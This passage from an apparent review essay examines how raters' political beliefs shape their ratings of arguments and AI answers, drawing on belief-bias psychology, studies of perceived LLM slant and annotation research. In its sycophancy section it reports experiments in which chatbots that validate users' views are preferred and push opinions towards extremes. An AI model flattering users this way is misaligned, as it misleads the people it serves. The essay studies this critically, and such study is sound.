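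Another possible explanation is that the arguments on each side differed in ways that appealed to different people. Supporters of gun control may value statistics, for example, and the arguments for gun control may have contained more of them. The third experiment, which had nearly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, made it possible to check this. For each topic, the left-leaning and right-leaning inconsistent arguments used essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Both left-leaning and right-leaning participants gave higher ratings to the version that matched their own politics.

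Differences in evidence or style can hardly explain this result, because the two versions had nearly the same content. However, the sentences were in a different order, and each version opened and closed with points for its own side. The comparison Hedrih describes also groups people by political leaning instead of by their belief about each claim, so it measures partisan congruence. Comparisons of how supporters of different parties rate AI answers do the same.

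### Does belief matter more than quality?

The title of Deans-Browne and Singmann's paper claims that beliefs affect ratings more than the quality of the argument does. This comparison depends heavily on which arguments the researchers chose as bad ones.

In the 2024 replication, the effect of belief across the whole scale, from "extremely false" to "extremely true", was 1.95 points. That is 1.3 times the gap between good and authority-based arguments, and 2.5 times the gap between good and inconsistent ones. Both ratios come from the same people's ratings and differ only in which bad arguments were compared with the good ones. Quality might have had a larger effect than belief if the bad arguments had been incoherent, and the ratio could have been far larger if they had been only slightly worse than the good ones. The belief scale has fixed ends, but the range of argument quality has no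 comparable limits.

Deans-Browne and colleagues also compare people with the most extreme beliefs. But two people whose beliefs are one step above and one step below the midpoint would differ by only 0.65 points when rating the same argument, less than the 0.79-point difference between a good argument and an inconsistent one.

A preference label compares two answers, so the table applies these averages to one person choosing between an argument for their own side and one against it. Each step towards a side on the belief scale raises the rating of the argument for that side and lowers the rating of the other, widening the gap by 0.65 points. The table is based on the assumption that a person at the midpoint of the scale would rate equally good arguments for the two sides the same.

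| Distance of belief from the midpoint | Both arguments good | Own side inconsistent, other side good | Own side authority-based, other side good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | own side leads by 0.65 | own side trails by 0.14 | own side trails by 0.80 |
| 2 steps | own side leads by 1.30 | own side leads by 0.51 | own side trails by 0.15 |
| 3 steps | own side leads by 1.95 | own side leads by 1.16 | own side leads by 0.50 |

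On these figures, someone with a mild opinion would usually choose the better argument, even when it opposed their view, but someone with an extreme opinion would choose a bad argument for their own side over a good one for the other. When the arguments are equally good, even someone with a mild opinion would favour the one that supports their view. Raters' beliefs should therefore influence labels most when the two answers are similar in quality, which may often be the case when both come from the same model.

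These are predicted differences in average ratings, and no participant made such a choice. Turning ratings into choices can also change the result. Deans-Browne and Singmann analysed data from the task in two ways in *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning*. Using the full rating scale, they found no evidence that belief affected how well people distinguished good arguments from bad. When they reduced each rating to one of two categories, people with stronger beliefs distinguished them better. They did not expect this and were unsure which method was right. Preference labels often record only a binary choice, so the simple addition in the table may not hold for them.

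### Bias or reasonable use of prior knowledge

Researchers disagree about whether people are making a mistake when they rate an argument lower because they doubt its conclusion.

Taber and Lodge think people are usually biased when they judge political arguments. In their view, a fair reader assesses new evidence independently of what they already believe, and only then combines the two. They argue that political topics trigger feelings before people have had time to think, and that people then try to be objective but fail, readily accepting arguments they agree with and looking for faults in the rest. When Taber and Lodge asked participants in one experiment to write down their thoughts, the participants argued against opposing arguments much more than against those they agreed with. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, likewise found that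 people spent longer examining arguments that conflicted with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them and judged them weaker.

The other view is that prior beliefs are evidence too. Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021), in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, note that checking new information against existing beliefs is often sensible if those beliefs rest on many reliable sources. They acknowledge that people may also be protecting beliefs that make them feel good or form part of their social identity.

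A small calculation shows how a reader with no such motive could produce the result that Lord, Ross and Lepper found. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the death penalty does not deter murder, and thinks any given study has a 50% chance of being sound. A sound study always finds the truth, while a flawed one is equally likely to find either result.

The chance that a study is sound and finds no deterrence is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and the chance that it is flawed and finds no deterrence is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the study finds no deterrence, the reader should therefore think it sound with probability 0.45/(0.45 + 0.25), or about 64%. If it finds deterrence instead, the two chances are 0.05 and 0.25, and the probability that it is sound is about 17%. A reader with the opposite belief should reach the opposite verdicts, even if the two studies used the same method.

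The same calculation explains how people can rate a study poorly and still learn from it. The reader starts with a 10% estimate of the chance that the death penalty deters murder. After reading the study that finds deterrence, she should raise that estimate to 25%, even though she thinks the study is probably flawed. This fits what Guess and Coppock found when they randomly varied the evidence.

Hahn and Oaksford (2007) developed a more general model of this kind. According to Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, the model implies that prior beliefs should have a sizeable effect on how good an argument seems to someone who weighs evidence by the rules of probability. Cruz, Hayes and colleagues go further in *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?*, arguing that the usual contrast between being logical and being swayed by belief is unnecessary in theories that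 extend logic to uncertain beliefs.

Most of the evidence fits either view. A careful reader may well spend longer on a surprising argument. People who know more about politics may show a strong effect because they are better at defending their side or because they have more knowledge to check an argument against. The inconsistent arguments with nearly identical sentences don't settle the question either, because when the evidence is mixed, a reader who already has good reason to accept one conclusion can reasonably find the argument for it more convincing.

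The reasonable-use view is weaker where participants are asked to judge only how well the evidence supports a conclusion, because an argument can give poor support for something true. The view is also less persuasive for claims about values, such as whether abortion should be legal, although arguments about values usually include factual statements that a reader may have grounds to doubt. Deans-Browne and colleagues report averages that combine factual claims, such as the cause of climate change, with claims about values, so these averages can't show whether the effect is larger for values.

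Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues tested one possible mechanism, that a congenial argument reminds readers of other things they know in its favour, and they credit the argument with this extra support. If so, readers should later be more likely to recognise congenial statements, including ones the argument never contained. In a surprise memory test, this happened only with inconsistent arguments, although belief also affected the ratings of good ones. The effect on memory was small, at 0.24 points on a six-point confidence scale. The researchers suspect a combination of reasonable inference and a mental shortcut, in which people judge a complicated argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether the evidence supports it.

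These studies measured people's beliefs rather than assigning them, and supporters of gun control differ from opponents in many other ways that could affect their ratings. Deans-Browne told Hedrih that his group next wants to manipulate beliefs directly. This could show whether beliefs cause the difference in ratings, but not whether the effect is reasonable, since a reasonable reader with a new belief would also change their ratings.

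The dispute affects how useful a preference label is. Suppose an AI answer claims that executions deter murder, and a rater who has read widely on the subject marks it down. If she is using her knowledge reasonably, her label contains information about whether the claim is true, and correcting for her beliefs would lose that information. If she is defending her side, the label mostly reflects what she already thought. The dispute also affects whether a company should look for better-informed raters. They should give better labels if raters use their knowledge reasonably, but might not if raters defend their side, given how consistently Taber and Lodge found the effect among people who knew a lot about politics.

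Even reasonable raters can make a reward model less accurate. If many of them took the same false belief from one newspaper, it would bias their labels in the same direction. When a question depends on values, a rater's reasonable confidence in their own position does not justify a company in teaching it to everyone.

### From short arguments to AI answers

The psychology experiments resemble rating answers to prompts that state no opinion. They can't show whether the congruence effect is the same size when a user has taken a side, or whether raters set their own opinions aside when trying to help someone else.

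The ratings in these experiments also do not translate into win–loss margins. A lead of 0.65 points in average ratings could mean that one argument wins nearly every comparison or only slightly more than half, depending on how much each person's ratings vary between arguments. Participants in the Everyday Belief Bias Task rated one argument per topic, whereas a rater comparing AI answers often sees two at once. Seeing both might make a gap in quality more obvious, but it might also draw attention to the fact that one answer agrees with the rater. The students in Lord, Ross and Lepper's experiment rated studies with opposite findings, which is closer to comparing two answers, but they read and rated the studies one after the other.

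The arguments were short and one-sided, while an AI answer to a political question may be several paragraphs long and not take a side. The inconsistent arguments contained points from both sides, but they are poor substitutes for a balanced answer because Deans-Browne and colleagues arranged the points so that each argument undermined itself before reaching a firm conclusion. The experiments therefore don't show how a committed supporter or opponent would rate a clear summary of both cases.

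The criterion matters too, because a rater choosing the more helpful answer has more room to decide what counts than a participant judging the quality of an argument. A strong opponent of the death penalty might consider an argument for keeping it well made but unhelpful. But if the user had asked for the best case for keeping it, the same rater might have to admit that the argument was what the user needed.

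The clarity of AI answers could also change the size of the effect. Scharrer and colleagues gave easy and difficult texts about the causes of climate change to 43 students in Germany who strongly believed that humans were responsible. Easier wording affected their judgments only when the text agreed with what they believed. If this holds more widely, clear writing will improve an AI answer's ratings more among raters who already agree with it. But the sample was small and included nobody who doubted that humans cause climate change, so the experiment can't show whether doubters respond the same way.

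## Experiments in which people with known views rate AI answers

Some experiments come closer to real labelling than the psychology studies do. Researchers who know each participant's party or position on the issue ask participants to judge how slanted, good or trustworthy language models' answers are. The best-known of these experiments seems to show that people of every party like neutral answers most, though the result depends heavily on who decides which answers are neutral. If people do prefer neutral answers, raters may care less about hearing their own opinions than the psychology studies suggest.

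### How Republicans and Democrats judged 24 models

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They then had 10,007 Americans compare the answers in pairs, which produced 180,126 assessments, or 18 per person. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* explains that the answers were anonymous, so nobody could mark one down for coming from a company they disliked.

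The questions were neutral. One was whether the United States should keep or abolish the death penalty. Another was whether the federal minimum wage should rise significantly or stay where it is (quoted in Shibu, 2025, *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models*). Because the questions contained no opinion to agree with, partisan congruence is the most likely reason for Republicans and Democrats to rate the same answer differently.

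Respondents, not the researchers, judged which answers were slanted. As Grimmer described in Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, respondents said which of two answers was more biased, or that both or neither were, and then gave the direction of the bias.

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that in these data, from May 2025, respondents saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats perceived a weaker one in those of seven. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's. Fox Business gives average scores for two models, with negative numbers meaning a slant towards Democrats. OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17, and respondents thought it leaned left on 27 topics and had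 no slant on the other three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02, and respondents thought it leaned left on six topics and right on three, and had no slant on 21.

*AI's Political Architecture* (Hall, 2025) describes how the same team repeated the exercise with the major models available in late summer 2025. Respondents now saw Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the most left-leaning, and Gemini as the only major model without a noticeable lean. Republicans again saw more left-wing slant than Democrats and independents did, but even Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five models.

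Hall sorted the answers from this later round into Republican-slanted, Democratic-slanted and unslanted. Republicans and Democrats each gave answers slanted towards their own party higher quality ratings than the other two groups of respondents did. Yet Republicans, Democrats and independents all rated unslanted answers highest. Hall calls these ratings "much higher" but doesn't give the size of the gap in his text. He concludes that Americans on the whole want neutral answers to contentious questions, not an AI that echoes their politics.

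A congruence effect would produce the differences seen between the parties. But both parties preferred unslanted answers, which suggests that the effect is weak. A Democrat who mainly wanted to hear Democratic opinions would have liked Democratic-slanted answers best.

### Who decides that an answer is neutral?

Respondents rated both the slant and the quality of the answers. Hall does not say whether he classed an answer as unslanted when the person rating its quality saw no slant in it, or when respondents on average saw none. If he used each person's own slant rating, a congruence effect alone could explain all his findings.

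In a hypothetical example, seven answers to one question are evenly spaced from −3 (strongly Democratic) to 3 (strongly Republican). A Democrat's view is at −1 and a Republican's is at 1. Each gives an answer 5 points for quality if it matches their view exactly, and one point less for each step away. Neither cares about neutrality, but each calls an answer unslanted if it is within one step of their own view.

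The Democrat will find the answers at −2, −1 and 0 unslanted and give them 4, 5 and 4 points. She will see the answer at −3 as slanted towards Democrats and give it 3 points, and she will see the answers at 1, 2 and 3 as slanted towards Republicans and give them 3, 2 and 1. The Republican's scores are the mirror image.

| How the rater classifies the answer | Democrat's average quality score | Republican's average quality score |
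|---|---|---|
| Slanted towards Democrats | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Unslanted | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Slanted towards Republicans | 2.0 | 3.0 |

This matches the pattern Hall reports. Each rater scores answers slanted their own way higher than the other rater does. Both give their highest scores to answers they call unslanted, even though they only want to read their own opinion.

The result changes if someone else classifies the answers. If only the answer at 0 counts as unslanted, the Democrat gives it 4 points and the three answers on the Democratic side an average of 4, so she no longer shows a preference for neutrality.

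Psychologists have good evidence that people's own views affect what they see as neutral. In 1985 Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same television news reports about a massacre in Beirut, and each group thought the reports were biased against its own side. Researchers call this the hostile media effect. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which Perloff describes the effect as widely replicated and most relevant to people who already feel strongly about an issue. Since such people see even-handed coverage as hostile, they may see coverage that leans slightly their way as fair.

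The hostile media effect could explain why Republicans saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did, but it can't explain why Democrats saw any. If Democrats had treated their own views as neutral, most of the models would have had to be further left than the typical Democrat to seem left-wing to them. It seems more likely that respondents judged slant partly by a standard shared by both parties. The invented raters above therefore rely too much on their own views, and the real distortion is probably smaller.

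People may not distinguish an answer's slant from its quality. Stray and colleagues asked participants whether they approved of an AI answer and whether it was biased, was fair, summarised the issue and included the user's view. The ratings all correlated strongly. They note that research on news credibility has likewise found that ratings of accuracy, fairness, completeness and objectivity mostly reflect one underlying judgment. Someone who dislikes an answer because it is badly written may therefore also call it biased, and answers rated as unbiased would then get better quality ratings for reasons unrelated to politics.

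The obvious remedy is to have one group of people judge slant and another judge quality. Using a language model to judge slant would be cheaper, but Hall reports that models' judgments of political bias often differ from the public's.

### Experiments that set the slant in advance

Another remedy is to tell the model which position to take, so that raters' opinions don't affect how researchers classify the answer. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall did a version of this in May 2025 by instructing models to be neutral. Harrison reports that respondents found the resulting answers better and less biased, and were more likely to trust them.

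This is stronger evidence for a preference for neutrality, but congruence could still account for part of it. Most respondents saw the models' usual answers as left-leaning, so an instruction to be neutral moved the answers towards Republicans' views. The Polarization Research Lab reports that perceived slant fell most among Republicans, and Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. If congruence played a part, Democrats would also have liked the neutral answers a little less, and an average over both parties could hide that.

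The neutral answers may also have contained more information. Harrison describes an answer from one of Alibaba's models that called for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. A neutral answer from a Google model gave strong arguments for both sides. A respondent who cared little about balance could still prefer the Google answer because it was more complete.

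Stray and colleagues ran the most informative experiment of this kind. They chose 20 disputed policy questions, such as whether abortion should be legal, recruited 7,434 Americans, and randomly assigned each participant four issues. For each issue, participants gave their own position, read one AI answer without knowing which model wrote it, and rated it on seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response". This produced 29,736 judgments of answers and 208,152 separate ratings.

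People's positions on an issue show much better than their party whether they agree with an answer about it. Stray and colleagues found that many participants held a mixture of liberal and conservative positions, and that views on the death penalty were almost unrelated to the main liberal–conservative divide. Party may therefore be a poor indicator of who agreed with the answer to the death penalty question in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study.

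For every prompt, Stray and colleagues collected ordinary answers from five models. They also had OpenAI's GPT 5.4 write an answer from each side's perspective, as well as a balanced answer that gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging that reasonable people disagree. The table shows average approval for GPT's four kinds of answer, with "strongly disagree" counted as 0 and "strongly agree" as 1. "Conservative" and "liberal" refer to the rater's position on the issue in the prompt, not their politics in general.

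| GPT's answer | Raters with the conservative position | Raters with the liberal position |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Ordinary answer, no stance requested | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Both groups rated their approval of answers for their own side 0.27 higher than for the other side, slightly more than one step on the five-step scale. Better writing on one side can't explain the gap, because the two kinds of one-sided answer had the same average approval across the two groups, about 0.61. The agreement premium can't explain it either, because equal numbers of prompts leaned each way and participants received them at random.

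The gap in Stray and colleagues' data, 27% of the rating range, is close to what would be expected from the Everyday Belief Bias Task results. In that task, someone two steps from the midpoint of the belief scale would favour their own side's argument by 1.3 points, or 26% of the rating range. The match may be partly luck, because the participants, questions and scales all differed, but it suggests that people favour AI answers that match their views about as strongly as they favour short written arguments that do.

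When Stray and colleagues set the slant of the answers themselves, both groups approved of answers for their own side more than balanced ones, by 0.06. Hall reports the opposite, a preference for neutral answers. The two studies asked about different things, since a person may think an answer is good without approving of it. Stray and colleagues' balanced answers also followed a rigid format that some participants found less clear than the models' ordinary answers. But the difference is what one would expect if some of Hall's respondents had judged answers they agreed with to be unslanted.

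The fairness ratings support this explanation. On average, participants rated a one-sided answer for their own position as fair as a balanced answer, or up to 2% fairer. If people find an argument for their own side as fair as a summary of both sides, their judgments of slant won't reliably identify neutral answers.

The same figures suggest how Hall could have found a preference for neutrality even if he classified answers by their average slant. Suppose that 70% of Democrats hold the liberal position on an issue, 30% hold the conservative one, and both groups rate answers as other people with their position do. Their average approval is (0.7 × 0.75) + (0.3 × 0.47), or about 0.67, for the liberal answer and about 0.69 for the balanced one. Democrats as a group would seem to prefer balance, even though those on each side of the issue preferred their own side's answer. At these approval rates,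 a party's members prefer the party's answer overall only if at least 78% of them hold the party's position.

The balanced answer is still a safe choice for a company that does not know its users' opinions. Participants slightly preferred answers that took their own side to balanced ones, but they disliked answers that took the other side much more strongly. A one-sided answer with an even chance of matching the reader's view gets an average approval of 0.61, compared with almost 0.69 for the balanced answer. Participants gave very low ratings to 14% of one-sided answers and 4% of balanced ones.

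The difference in approval between balanced answers and answers on a participant's own side varied by issue. On abortion, people with the conservative position approved of the balanced answer 26% less than the answer on their own side. On moving police funding to social services, people with the liberal position approved of the balanced answer 14% less. Since the balanced answers always gave each side a paragraph, Stray and colleagues attribute the lower approval to participants who disapproved of including the other side at all. One participant objected to a balanced answer about school vouchers because they thought the issue did not have two sides.

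The experiment also suggests that if a company replaced GPT's ordinary answers with balanced ones, approval would rise from 0.60 to 0.68 among people with conservative positions and fall from 0.72 to 0.69 among people with liberal ones. Average approval would rise despite the small drop among liberals, much as it did in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's test of the neutrality instruction.

Participants gave their positions just before they read the answers, which might have encouraged them to give ratings consistent with those positions. Deans-Browne and Singmann found no sign of this effect in their own task. The statement "I approve of this AI response" is a bigger concern, because it invites people to express an opinion about the issue. Raters asked to pick the more helpful answer might show a smaller gap.

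### Fact-checking by chatbots with a political side

Participants in these studies rated text. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) had people talk to chatbots with a political leaning and measured whether they accepted what the chatbots told them.

The researchers built a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot from the same model, GPT 5.1. Each had instructions to reflect its side's principles and could search only that side's news outlets. Participants rated how far they trusted eight political headlines, some true and some false, from "completely distrust" to "completely trust". They then questioned a chatbot about each headline and rated the headline again. In the first experiment, which recruited 412 people, participants used one chatbot for half the headlines and the other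 for the rest. In the second, which recruited 293, participants chose which chatbot to use.

Chatbots changed people's trust in true and false headlines even when the chatbot's politics conflicted with the user's. For false headlines, the political distance users perceived between themselves and the chatbot did not affect how much their trust fell. For true headlines, it mattered only when the headline came from the other side of politics. Trust then rose less if users also saw the chatbot as politically distant, and more if they saw it as moderate.

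These mostly null results may be consistent with the large gap that Stray and colleagues found, because the two experiments measured different things. Stray and colleagues asked whether people approved of the answer, while He and colleagues asked whether they trusted the headline. A conservative could accept a left-leaning chatbot's verdict on a headline and still give its answer a low rating, just as Guess and Coppock's participants learned from studies on either side of the death penalty debate. The headlines were also true or false, so a user could judge the verdict by its evidence, whereas Stray and colleagues deliberately chose questions about values.

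Measuring congruence by how people perceive a chatbot has another problem. Participants described the chatbots' politics in a survey at the end of the experiment, after using them. Someone whose favourite headline had just failed a fact-check might therefore have described the chatbot as further from their own politics. The same problem arises when one person judges both slant and quality.

Wrong or inconclusive verdicts from the chatbots also changed people's trust, which is a reason to survey raters before they read an answer.

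In a survey experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), 2,144 Americans had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. Some first read a short message saying that the chatbot was biased against their party. This warning reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28% compared with a neutral message.

The experiment shows that people are less willing to accept what an AI tells them when they suspect it of hostility. A similar suspicion might also lower their ratings of its answers, although DiGiuseppe and Robison's main result concerns persuasion. The transcripts indicate that the warnings also changed the conversations, so people in the two groups probably read different answers. The drop in persuasion therefore did not come only from people reading the same text more sceptically.

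### When participants tell the chatbot what they think

In experiments on sycophancy, participants usually talk to a chatbot that agrees or disagrees with them and then rate it. *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports three such experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four models. Participants preferred chatbots that validated their views to ones that challenged them, and were more likely to choose the validating chatbots. After a short conversation with an agreeable chatbot, their opinions became more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect.

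Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied personal advice in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Across two experiments with 1,604 participants, people rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. In one experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives, and those who talked to the sycophantic model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.

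Both sets of experiments provide good evidence that people rate chatbot replies more highly when the replies agree with them. But participants rated only replies to their own opinions, never replies to someone they disagreed with, so the results don't separate a preference for replies that agree with the user from a preference for replies that match the rater's own opinion.

Cheng and colleagues' participants had another reason to like agreement, because the answers concerned their own behaviour. Someone who has quarrelled with a friend would prefer to hear that the friend was at fault. A rater who only reads about the quarrel has no such stake, even if they agree with the person who wrote the message. Ratings of such advice may therefore overstate how much people would reward agreement about a public issue such as taxes.

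Rathje and colleagues separated two features of the agreeable chatbots. The one-sided selection of facts made people's opinions more extreme, while the validation made the conversation more enjoyable. This is useful to anyone designing a less sycophantic assistant, but it doesn't show how much of a participant's reaction came from being the user and how much came from holding the opinion.

Participants also saw the chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and the ones that disagreed as highly biased. This matters for the supposed preference for neutrality because, if Hall's respondents made the same mistake to any degree, some of the answers they called unslanted were answers they agreed with.

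### Prompts that state an opinion the rater may not share

To separate the two effects, an experiment needs raters with known views to judge answers to prompts that state an opinion they don't share. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's questions stated no opinion, and Hall lists questions that presuppose a political leaning as future work. In a study by He and colleagues, participants wrote their own questions to the chatbots, so the researchers did not control what opinions, if any, the questions stated.

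Stray and colleagues' experiment does have the necessary combination, although they designed it for another purpose. Their prompts were lightly edited posts from Reddit, an online forum. Each issue had two prompts for each of five positions: strongly for the policy, for it, neutral, against it and strongly against it. Participants received prompts at random, so a supporter of the policy was as likely to see a prompt against it as one for it. Among prompts that stated an opinion, the expected opinion overlap was therefore 50%, however many raters supported the policy.

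Four-fifths of the prompts took a side, as did two of the eight answers to each prompt. In about 5,900 judgments, both the prompt and the answer took a side and the rater's position was on record. These judgments could be used to compare raters who shared the prompt's opinion with raters who opposed it.

Stray and colleagues report that answers to charged prompts received lower approval than answers to neutral ones, especially the models' ordinary answers. Their main analysis considers how charged a prompt was, but not whether its opinion matched the rater's. The lower approval could have several causes. A model that gives in to an angry prompt may annoy raters on the other side, and a model that resists may annoy raters who share the anger. Averaged over all raters, both reactions look like a general dislike of answers to charged prompts.

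Participants' comments suggest that some of them thought about the user. Participants sometimes complained that an answer they disliked ignored the user's perspective or concerns, or praised a balanced answer for staying impartial even when it disagreed with the user. These comments can't show how much raters reward agreement with someone else's opinion. Stray and colleagues have released their prompts, answers and ratings, so other researchers could estimate this without recruiting new participants.

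## Annotation studies that record raters' politics and attitudes

Annotation is labelling text so that AI systems can learn from the labels. Researchers who study it often record raters' politics, usually to find out whether liberals and conservatives label the same text differently. They sometimes do, but that alone doesn't show that raters favour answers matching their own opinions.

### Different standards or a congruence effect?

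Suppose liberals and conservatives score answers about the death penalty from 1 to 5. The invented scores in this table show two ways the groups could differ.

| Invented example | Position of the answer | Liberal raters | Conservative raters | Conservatives minus liberals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different standards | Liberal | 3.0 | 3.5 | +0.5 |
| Different standards | Conservative | 3.0 | 3.5 | +0.5 |
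| Congruence effect | Liberal | 3.5 | 3.0 | −0.5 |
| Congruence effect | Conservative | 3.0 | 3.5 | +0.5 |

In the first two rows, conservatives rate every answer more generously. In the last two, the more generous group switches when the answer's political slant switches, as a congruence effect requires.

The two patterns affect preference labels differently. If a conservative rater gives every answer an extra half point, that generosity cancels out when the rater compares two answers. A congruence effect remains in the comparison because it raises the rating of the answer that matches the rater's opinions and lowers the rating of the other.

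A study that reports only the average gap between the groups can mislead. If half the answers take each side, the congruence effect in the table produces an average gap of zero, and a researcher might conclude that politics doesn't matter. If 80% of the answers take the conservative side, the same effect produces an average gap of (0.8 × 0.5) − (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.3 points, and conservatives appear to be more generous raters.

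A gap between conservative and liberal raters is evidence that they favour their own opinions only if it also reverses with the answer's position, rather than with some other feature of the text. For example, if conservatives were stricter than liberals about swearing but more lenient about insults, the gap would reverse between the two kinds of text even though nobody was rewarding an opinion they shared.

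### Toxicity labels and beliefs about race

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, an early study of raters' attitudes, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans how offensive and how racist they found 15 social media posts. Five posts contained swear words, five used African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans) and five expressed anti-Black views. Participants then reported their politics and answered questions about seven attitudes. One set of questions measured what the researchers call racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists or resenting racial minorities.

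The table shows how strongly some of these measures correlated with ratings of offensiveness. A positive number means that people who scored higher on the measure found the posts more offensive.

| Measure | Anti-Black posts | Posts with swearing |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | 0.17 |
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | not significant |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | not significant |
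| Traditional values | −0.21 | 0.25 |

Conservatives found the anti-Black posts less offensive than liberals did, but the posts with swearing more offensive. They seem to have had a stricter standard for bad language, which fits the correlation with traditional values. This reversal is not a congruence effect, since one of the posts with swearing complained about mosquito bites and took no political position that raters could agree with.

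The anti-Black posts come closer because several expressed an opinion, including one that played down anti-Black racism by comparing it with the past treatment of Italians. People who deny racial inequality probably agree with that post, and they found the anti-Black posts less offensive. But the study had no equally harsh posts from the other side, such as ones that mock people who deny racism, so these participants might simply be more tolerant of harsh remarks about any group. Participants who thought offensive speech should be unrestricted also rated the anti-Black posts as less offensive.

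The racist beliefs scale predicted these ratings better than politics did. Based on the squared correlations, racist beliefs accounted for about 26% of the variation in ratings and politics for about 14%. This would be expected if the beliefs themselves matter and politics is only a rough guide to them, but a scale made of several questions also tends to measure people more precisely than a single label. Participants answered the attitude questions after rating the posts, so some may have adjusted their answers to fit their ratings.

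In a second study, Sap and colleagues tried to imitate ordinary annotation work by having 173 people rate 571 posts, with six raters per post. Raters with more racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings, but the association between politics and these ratings was no longer significant. Conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive and more racist than liberals did. In the first study, conservatives had rated such posts as only slightly more racist, and politics had made no significant difference to how offensive people found them.

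### How 1,095 people scored AI answers

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of AI answers instead of social media posts. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five answers and rated each one for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, gender stereotyping and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings.

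All the prompts concerned gender, and some were hostile. A model without safety training wrote the answers under five conditions. Four added an instruction to answer as a Republican voter, as someone who believes in patriarchy, as an empathetic person, or with a focus on equality, and the fifth added no instruction.

The paper's abstract reports that conservatives rated answers 27.9% higher than liberals did on emotional awareness. The detailed results give 27.1% for emotional awareness and 27.9% for sensitivity, defined as being thoughtful, encouraging and open. Both figures are differences in odds, not in scores. If a liberal had a 50% chance of agreeing that an answer was emotionally aware, an otherwise similar conservative would have a 56% chance.

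Conservatives and liberals did not differ significantly in their ratings of toxicity, stereotyping or helpfulness. The estimated difference in odds was only 0.4% for helpfulness, which is the closest of the five measures to what raters usually judge when they compare answers.

None of these results shows a congruence effect or rules one out. Ali and colleagues estimated how ratings differed by raters' politics across all the answers combined, and did not test whether that difference changed with the instruction given to the model. Conservatives may have given higher ratings for emotional awareness whatever the answer said. On helpfulness, conservatives might have favoured the Republican answers and liberals the equality-focused ones, and the two preferences could have cancelled out.

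A better test using the same data would check whether the gap between conservatives and liberals reverses between the "Republican voter" answers and the "focus on equality" answers. It would also help to check what each answer argued, since an answer may not take the position its instruction called for. One prompt asked why Australian women were so aggressive and stupid, and the answer accepted the premise and tried to explain it. An answer to a similar prompt rejected the insult and praised women. A rater's own view of women might affect both scores, but politics is only weak evidence of that view, and even weaker when the sample combines American and German conservatives.

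Ali and colleagues also trained separate copies of seven models on equal numbers of ratings from liberals and from conservatives. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' answers. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings.

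This result is possible even though conservatives gave the higher scores, because DPO trains a model on which answers are rated above others. A rater who is generous to every answer provides little of that information. Liberals may have distinguished more sharply between emotionally aware answers and the rest. Another possibility is that GPT-4o-mini's idea of emotional awareness is closer to liberals' than to conservatives'. Its scores matched human experts' 85% of the time in a check of 50 answers, but the experts could share its standards.

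The experiment therefore shows that political differences in ratings can carry over into a model's tone. It didn't measure whether the models took liberal or conservative positions, so it couldn't detect the influence of a congruence effect.

PRISM, the dataset from Kirk and colleagues in which people rate replies to their own prompts, could provide another test because participants completed a survey before rating any answers. If the survey recorded an attitude relevant to an answer's position, a researcher could check whether people with opposing attitudes reversed their ratings when the position changed. The neutral prompts would be the most useful because they involve no agreement premium.

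### Finding biased words in news

A study of media bias did vary the political slant of the text. Hinterreiter (2026), in *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias*, gave 214 Americans short statements taken from news articles. In the main test, participants read six statements about abortion, some left-wing, some right-wing and some centrist, and clicked on the words they considered biased. Three researchers had already labelled the biased words.

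The study measured partisan congruence, meaning whether a statement's slant matched the participant's politics. If people overlook bias on their own side, they should find fewer of the labelled words in congruent statements.

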